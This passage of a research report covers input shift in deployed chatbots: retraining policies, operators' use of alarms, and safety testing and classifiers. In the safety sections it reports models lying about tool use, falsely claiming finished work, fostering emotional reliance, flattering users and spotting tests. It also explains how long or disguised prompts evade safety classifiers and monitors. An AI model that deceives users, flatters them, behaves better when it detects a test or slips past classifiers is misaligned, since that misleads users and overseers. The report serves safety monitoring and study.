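The researchers compared this forecasting method with detectors that retrain whenever they find a change. On electricity price data, the best schedule in hindsight never retrained when α was 0.9 and retrained 5.6 times on average when α was 0.1. A detector called ADWIN retrained once on average in both cases because it doesn't account for cost. The forecasting method retrained 0.1 and 2.5 times on average, and its total cost was lower than ADWIN's in both cases (2.69 against 3.27, and 2.24 against 2.47). It had the lowest cost of any practical method on six of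 seven datasets. On the seventh, the cost was slightly lower with CARA, an algorithm from *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) that also weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of a stale model. None of the datasets contained chatbot prompts. The forecasting method also requires records of several past models.

Even retraining on a fixed schedule can work better than retraining on a trigger. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 simulations in which each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. The table gives accuracy after a change in artificial data, for models that were not updated between retrainings.

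| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Retrain when errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Retrain when ADWIN detects a change in errors | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The threshold policy often used up its retrainings on random variation before the real change arrived, while ADWIN missed many gradual changes. The triggers did better only when conditions kept switching back and forth, and that advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

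Delays in training and release can also disrupt a retraining schedule. In one of Dasari's slower settings, training and releasing a model took 520 steps, so a schedule of retraining every 500 steps skipped every second run because the previous model was not yet ready. An operator can avoid this by making the interval longer than the whole process of training, testing and release.

These simulations used simple linear models that received the correct answer immediately after each prediction, but chatbot operators rarely get answers that quickly. The triggers were also based on errors rather than inputs. Dasari's work on a fraud dataset is more relevant to input shift. Between the first and second halves of the data, 190 of 428 features shifted significantly, but accuracy did not consistently fall. An operator who retrained because of that shift would probably have gained little.

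The operator of a small fine-tuned model can test the benefit of retraining directly instead of inferring it from a shift score. They can train a candidate on recent prompts at regular intervals, compare it with the current model on a fresh sample, and release it only if it does better. Shift measurements can still help by identifying slices that need extra test prompts. Regular retraining is too expensive for a large model, so it is more important to know what has changed before starting.

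### Choosing between retraining and other responses

Retraining is only one way to respond to a shift, and often not the cheapest. The right choice depends on what changed and why the model's answers are poor.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain | The model does badly on a broad kind of request, and good answers are available to learn from | The assistant makes calculation errors in doses for many drugs |
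| Change the system prompt or add a filter | A simple rule prevents the error | The assistant forgets to ask for a child's weight |
| Update the retrieved documents | The facts have changed | A regulator lowers the maximum dose of a painkiller |
| Add test cases | The operator doesn't know how good the answers are | Only 100 of 10,000 test prompts concern doses |
| Do nothing | The answers are as good as before | The share of code prompts rises from 20% to 21% |

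*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study of 18 engineers, describes a customer-support chatbot that might invent a shop's opening hours. The chatbot's engineers suppressed any suggested reply that contained a time of day, which worked better than trying to retrain the model. Microsoft's engineers also made their Excel repair without retraining, by changing the information the model received.

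An alarm that reports only a distance gives the operator no basis for choosing a response from the table. With the description "asks for a medicine dose", the operator knows which test cases to write, but not whether the model gets doses wrong. Adding test cases is therefore usually the best first step, because the results help the operator choose among the other responses. If the errors all concern one drug, new documents may be enough, but errors across many drugs are a reason to retrain.

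### What operators do with alarms

None of the engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* had a scientific procedure for deciding how often to retrain. One organization retrained every day so that nobody had to worry about stale models. Another started a new run every three or four hours, as soon as the last one finished. Engineers often complained about data alarms because many went off when the model was working well. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action.

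Another engineer in the study doubted that explanations help. This engineer could look back at the data and attribute a fall in performance to a slight change in users' behaviour, but did not expect that to prevent the problem: "Is that useful? Probably not." The objection applies most to explanations that come after performance has fallen. A description of dose questions produced while their share is still growing leaves time to test the model's answers.

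The 13 practitioners interviewed for *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi, 2022) wanted monitoring results that were easy to understand and act on. But according to *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), people who receive an alert often have to match signals from different systems by hand, contact other teams and consult experts. They also often lack the labels they need to tell whether a shift did harm.

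Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners. About 40% said that finding and fixing a problem took from three days to more than a week. When asked what monitoring tools should improve, they chose automatic set-up most often (19% of all choices), while recommended fixes received 12% and explanations of causes 7%. This suggests that operators prefer recommended fixes to explanations. But a survey of preferences cannot show which kind of information leads to better decisions, and a tool that recommends a fix without identifying the cause may recommend the wrong one.

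There is little evidence about how monitoring affects decisions. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 sources published by researchers and companies. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, nine evaluated theirs in live use and two tested theirs with users in a controlled setting. The review found much more evidence about whether tools detect problems than about how they affect the people who use them.

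### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether operators make better decisions with an explanation of a shift than with only an alarm. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls for user studies of drift explanations. *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (2022) proposes a method for producing such explanations but offers no general automated way to measure whether people can interpret them.

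Two user studies asked participants to identify the cause of a shift or a failure, but neither asked them to choose between retraining, a cheaper repair and doing nothing. In *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data* (2021), participants used different visual tools to look for the sources of a shift between sets of images, and named up to five. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023), participants saw a simulated agent fail and said which feature of the scene they believed had caused it.

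The missing experiment would use perhaps 20 cases built from real chatbot logs, each with a reference sample, a later batch of prompts and a working model. The researchers would try every available response in advance and have people check the model's answers to the following month's prompts under each one, so that they knew the consequences of each choice. Some cases should involve a large but harmless shift, and others a small but dangerous one, such as the growth in dose questions. In a few, the model should have changed while the prompts stayed the same.

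Engineers who run chatbots would then be randomly assigned to one of three groups, all with the same alarm, access to the prompts and amount of time. The first group would get nothing more. The second would also get descriptions from a real diffing tool, mistakes included, along with the share of each sample that each description fits. The third would get no descriptions but could have extra answers checked, at the same cost as producing the descriptions. The third group is needed to test whether an operator should spend money on explanations or on labels.

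The main result should be how much more each engineer's choice costs than the best available one. Asking engineers whether the descriptions felt useful would not be enough, because a convincing but irrelevant description, such as "is a short question", could make them more confident in a bad decision.

The experiment would not have to be very large. Suppose engineers make the right decision 50% of the time when they get only an alarm and 65% of the time when they get a description. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need about 170 independent decisions per group. If each engineer handles eight cases, and decisions by the same engineer are slightly correlated (0.1), each group needs about 36 engineers. Preparing the cases would probably cost more than recruiting the participants.

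Engineers in a study know that every alarm deserves their attention, but at work some alarms don't. A company could follow up by attaching descriptions to a random half of its live alarms and comparing error rates in the affected slices a month later. The experiment should exclude alarms about prompts where a wrong answer could injure someone, because withholding a description could cause harm.

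## What shift measurements contribute to safety testing and safeguards

Input shift makes safety test results less reliable, as it does for any other test. It also weakens safety classifiers, which are separate programs that check prompts or replies for harmful content, because developers train and test them on a fixed collection of text. Measuring live traffic can help an operator keep the tests and classifiers up to date.

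### Replaying recent conversations with a new model

OpenAI has begun to test new models on its users' recent conversations before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method, called Deployment Simulation. The team draws user messages at random from the current model's traffic and keeps each conversation up to that message. The candidate model writes a new reply. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and an LLM judge labels each reply for known kinds, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies with each label is the forecast rate of that behaviour after release. Once the model is released, the team runs the same judge on real traffic and compares the two rates.

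The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It left out business accounts, API traffic, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so the main results apply to ordinary chats.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of how often a behaviour would occur had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000 replies, an error of that size means the true rate is about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

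Williams and colleagues compared the method with OpenAI's conventional test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some disallowed content changed by at least half between one model and the next. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases and the conventional test in seven. Three of the conventional test's six failures were ties, because it had found no extremist content from either model. But an operator cannot know in advance which rates will change that much, and the gap was smaller over all 27 cases. The simulation was right in 20 of them and the conventional test in 16.

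A forecast that assumed no change from the previous model's rates was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the real rates in 11 of 20 categories and had no overall advantage. It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, but in only three of the nine more stable ones. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

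OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered. Williams and colleagues explain that they revised the forecasts after the model's release, when they improved the simulation, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The results therefore could not have influenced the revision, but the final forecasts came too late to inform the release.

Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognize a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from tests or real use, it classified 99% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, conventional tests would overstate how well it behaves in real use.

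### When the mix of prompts changes before release

Deployment Simulation uses the old model's traffic to predict the new model's behaviour, so any input shift between the two adds error. To measure this error, Williams and colleagues used the same simulation software to run GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.2's period and from its own. The two sets of conversations were between six weeks and three and a half months apart, and GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies in the first set, while GPT-5.4 had written those in the second.

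If the simulation had reproduced the live system perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Most of the larger errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from differences between the simulation and the live system. Input shift was therefore the smaller problem over a few months of ordinary chat. Williams and colleagues warn that this may not hold after a major new feature, a world event or a change in the tools a model can use. They also found that failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, which suggests using the most recent conversations. Changes to the system prompt during those weeks may explain some of the variation.

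The medicine example shows how a launch could cause a larger error. Suppose a candidate model gets 20% of dose questions wrong. If 1% of the replayed conversations concern doses, the forecast is 2,000 wrong dose answers per million prompts. If a pharmacy chain then links to the assistant and the share rises to 3%, the real number is 6,000. An operator who expects the link can correct the forecast by multiplying the error rate on dose questions by their expected share of traffic. A replay of 200,000 conversations would include about 2,000 dose questions, enough to estimate the 20% error rate to within two percentage points. A distance between old and new prompts is not enough for this correction, because the operator needs to know which slice will grow. The correction fails for requests missing from the old conversations, such as questions about a new drug.

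Sample size limits the method too. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At a rate of one in 200,000, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain no cases more than a third of the time.

### Testing with conversations from 2023 and 2024

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat could replace it. They had five recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared failure rates in 19 categories with the same models' rates in live traffic. The study is a natural experiment on stale inputs because the models and the judge were the same for both sets of conversations, and WildChat was two to three years old by then.

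The correlation between predicted and live rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within about a factor of 11 of the live rate. If the prediction is 10 cases per 100,000, the live rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 110. Because the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, the predictions can separate common failures from very rare ones, but they are too imprecise for most release decisions. Williams and colleagues made a similar comparison for three of the models and found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent traffic.

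The errors were about 37 times as large in six categories as in the rest. Sheahan and Carroll consider these six the most relevant to agentic work, in which a model uses tools or carries out longer tasks. The six include lying about tools, promising to work in the background, and claiming to have finished work that is not done. WildChat has few agentic conversations. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

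The figure of 37 probably reflects a few extreme errors, because the study gives an average error of only 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, including these six. A typical agentic category therefore cannot have been 37 times worse than the others. Old prompts may not be the only cause of the error, since tools are hard to simulate even with recent conversations. But with recent conversations, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were within a factor of about 2.5 for five of the six categories, and only calculator hacking was far off. This supports the view that missing kinds of use caused much of the error.

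The result gives an operator a reason to measure shift by category. An old test set can still give a rough estimate of how often a model produces hateful or violent text, even after users have changed a great deal, but it is a poor guide to how often the model lies about its tools. A single distance between WildChat and current traffic would make both results look equally outdated, whereas a description such as "more requests that require tools" shows which tests to replace. As with LENS, where the size of a shift did not predict the loss in quality, how much harm a shift does depends on which inputs have changed.

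Replacing the agentic tests requires simulated tools as well as new prompts, because an unreleased model should not act on live systems. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had another language model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulating model could also use the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only network access.

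### The sycophancy episode

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, shows what can happen when people start to use a model in ways that its tests do not cover. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than the company had seen a year earlier. Although this change did not cause the model's sycophancy, it made the flattery more harmful, because a model that flatters people seeking such advice may encourage an impulsive decision or reinforce their anger.

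The update looked good in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in the trial liked it. Afterwards the company added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to testers' judgement, and decided that problems with a model's behaviour or personality could block a release. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback.

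The published accounts don't establish whether measurement or public complaints led to the rollback. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and says it spent two days monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began the rollback on Monday. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the rollback followed widespread complaints of flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the update to Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this". Complaints probably at least hastened the decision, but they were also among the signals OpenAI was monitoring, so the two explanations overlap.

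None of these accounts suggests that a measured shift in prompts led to the rollback. OpenAI describes the growth in conversations about personal advice as a lesson it learned afterwards and gives no figure for it. A monthly count of these conversations could have given the company a reason to write a sycophancy test before the release, but it might not have changed the decision to release, since OpenAI already had a warning from its testers and set it aside.

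Deployment Simulation, the newer method, has not solved this problem. It tracks "emotional reliance", in which a model encourages unhealthy dependence on itself. For GPT-5.4, it forecast a slight fall from the previous model's 12.6 cases per 100,000 replies to 10.6, but the rate rose to 32.1.

### Safety classifiers on longer and newer inputs

Safety classifiers can miss more harmful content when prompts get longer. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short passages, some of them harmful, inside neutral Wikipedia text. They tested 15 classifiers on the combined text, counting the strict and lenient settings of two models separately. As the text grew from about 250 words to 32,000, the share of harmful passages that the classifiers caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. WildGuard-7B's share fell from 86% to almost zero, while that of the most robust classifier, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B,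 fell from 84% to 69%.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether length alone reduces detection by filling the whole text with copies of the harmful passage. Detection fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% when the filler was harmless. Most of the loss with harmless filler therefore comes from dilution, which also hides small slices of inputs in a drift score. Splitting a long prompt into pieces and checking each one reduces this dilution.

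*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Google DeepMind, in probes trained to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that use the internal activations of the model they protect. One probe trained on short prompts missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of long ones. Training on long prompts cut the misses to about 1% but cost 22 times as much. The researchers then redesigned the probe to score short stretches of text and use the highest score. Trained only on short prompts, the new probe missed 3% of long attacks, but it wrongly flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, up from none.

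Because the researchers knew that length was the problem, they could choose a redesign over expensive retraining. Prompt length is among the easiest properties to monitor, and Seegmiller and Preum noticed that later WildChat prompts tended to be longer. If a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects a shift in length, the operator should therefore retest its safety classifiers on long prompts, even if users are still asking about the same topics.

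A classifier's reference data can go out of date in the same way. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines a classifier that compares each prompt with a bank of short examples. Among short prompts, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one 78% of the time. Among prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, that fell to 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

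Accuracy can fall even further on text from new sources. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that identified harmful prompts with more than 98% accuracy on data similar to their training data. On other datasets, their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns in the text instead of what makes a request harmful. Switching datasets is a more abrupt change than most services see from one month to the next, but the result shows that high accuracy on familiar data does not guarantee high accuracy on new data.

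### Signals tied to harm

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested which signals would warn an operator that a toxicity classifier needs updating. They monitored the overall wording of comments, the amount of abuse aimed at identity groups, and several measures of the classifier's own behaviour. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on earlier posts from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, and tested it on later ones. In the other, they trained on a different collection and tested on DynaHate, which contains hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers.

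| Signal | Needs labels | Alarm threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in overall wording | No | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Rise in share of comments attacking an identity group | Yes | 0.005 | 0.033 (alarm) | Not available |
| Rise in classifier's uncertainty | No | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.219 (alarm) |
| Rise in average predicted toxicity | No | 0.03 | −0.001 | 0.141 (alarm) |
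| Rise in share of comments that are toxic but missed | Yes | 0.005 | 0.012 (alarm) | 0.131 (alarm) |

The overall distance raised no alarm in either experiment. This is weaker evidence against the measure than it seems, because the researchers set the thresholds by hand, and a threshold of 0.25 would have caught the shift to DynaHate. The Civil Comments result is more informative because every signal that raised an alarm needed labels, while the classifier's uncertainty and predictions barely changed. A classifier can miss more abuse without becoming less confident, so an operator needs people or an independent judge to label some recent text.

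Xin and colleagues then updated the classifier with 800 recent comments. They compared a random selection, balanced between toxic and harmless comments, with one that favoured misclassified comments and uncertain cases. The second selection gave better recall (the share of toxic comments caught).

| Update | Recall, Civil Comments | Recall, DynaHate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 71.1% |
| 800 random comments | 85.0% | 81.7% |
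| 800 selected comments | 87.8% | 85.2% |

On DynaHate, most of the gain came from training on any recent comments, and choosing them carefully added 3.5 points. Some of the gain may come from the classifiers' cut-off scores rather than from training. The researchers set the updated classifiers' cut-offs on recent data, aiming for 85% recall, but kept the old classifier's cut-off, which was set on old data. Lowering the old classifier's cut-off would also have raised its recall.

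The updated DynaHate classifier was still poor. Its published recall and accuracy imply that it flagged about 71% of harmless comments, up from 63% before the update. On Civil Comments, the update was a real improvement, because recall rose while the share of harmless comments flagged stayed at about 21%. A classifier can catch more abuse by flagging more of everything, so an operator should check the rates of both missed abuse and wrongly flagged harmless comments before accepting an update.

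### How far a new harm spreads before an alarm

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) measured how common a new kind of harm becomes before a monitor detects it. The monitor uses a safety classifier's internal activations to estimate how likely each of the classifier's verdicts is to be wrong, and a CUSUM test raises an alarm when doubtful verdicts become more common. The monitor needs no new labels while it runs. The researchers added prompts and replies from one unfamiliar harm category at a time, increasing that category's share of traffic steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items.

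The monitor detected the new category in all 100 runs, but by then the category typically made up 11.5% of traffic, and about 420 of its items had arrived. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the classifier's scores typically detected it at 13.4%. That test gave no false alarms in 90 runs without a shift, while the monitor gave 14, so the monitor's faster detection may partly reflect a looser setting. The experiment does not show whether either method would detect a harm that levelled off at 3% of traffic, as dose questions do in the example.

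After each alarm, Sandoval and Topcu labelled recent items and refitted the small models that estimate errors. In 79 of 100 cases, refitting returned the system to its earlier standard without retraining the classifier, usually with about 600 labels. But it improved detection in only 44 of those 79 cases, so some of the 79 may not have needed a repair.

In further tests, several new harms were introduced one after another, and each was added to the monitor's reference data after a repair. In two of the five sequences, a later harm never raised an alarm. Repeatedly adding new misuse to the reference data can therefore make the next kind harder to detect.

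Customers often notice a new harm before a monitor does. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety classifier that the security company Sangfor updates from live traffic. The company learns of new harm categories mainly through customers, because the requests look ordinary and an anomaly detector doesn't flag them. In the paper's tests, a competing system that updates itself only when it detects unusual text never reacted to two of the new categories.

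Sangfor also searches for new categories automatically. Its system finds conversations that are far from the training data in embedding space and groups them. People review every group of at least 30 and decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in use or noise. Their explanation of the shift determines the response, because all three can produce the same novelty score but only a new harm calls for an update. After people confirm a new threat, an update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours of work under the earlier manual process.

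### Rare and disguised misuse

The most serious misuse may be too rare to affect any overall measure. Suppose ten conversations in a million involve an attempt at serious harm, and a classifier catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 1,009 conversations, or about 1,018 if the misuse doubled. That increase is far smaller than the normal variation between samples. A new group of harmless users, such as students on a computer security course, could easily add hundreds of flags. Clio found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged many requests for help with CVs, so even ordinary requests can add false flags.

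Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations where failures are likely, then correcting the estimated failure rate for the oversampling. Suppose a dangerous slice makes up 0.1% of traffic and the model fails in one in 1,000 of those conversations, or one in a million of all conversations. A random sample of 200,000 conversations would contain about 200 from the slice and probably no failures, while a sample of 20,000 from the slice alone would include about 20 failures. Multiplying the failure rate in that sample by the slice's share of traffic gives the rate of these failures across all traffic, to within about 45%. A service with a million conversations a day would need 20 days to collect 20,000 from the slice, or it could replay stored ones. This method requires the operator to have already identified the slice, so the operator should also check a random sample to find failures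 elsewhere.

Oversampling can still miss disguised requests. People who want to misuse a model have a reason to make their requests look ordinary, and a labeller that is fooled will leave those requests out of the dangerous slice. In the Gemini study, the redesigned probe missed 9% of plain short attacks but 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose. Disguise can also mislead operators. If users learn to get past a classifier, the number of flagged conversations falls, and an operator who relies on that number may conclude that misuse has declined.

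OpenAI therefore still uses red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards, alongside its simulations. Investigators can also look for patterns across linked accounts, as Anthropic's did with Clio. When either method finds a new disguise, the operator can add examples of it to the classifier's tests without waiting for it to become common enough to shift the traffic.
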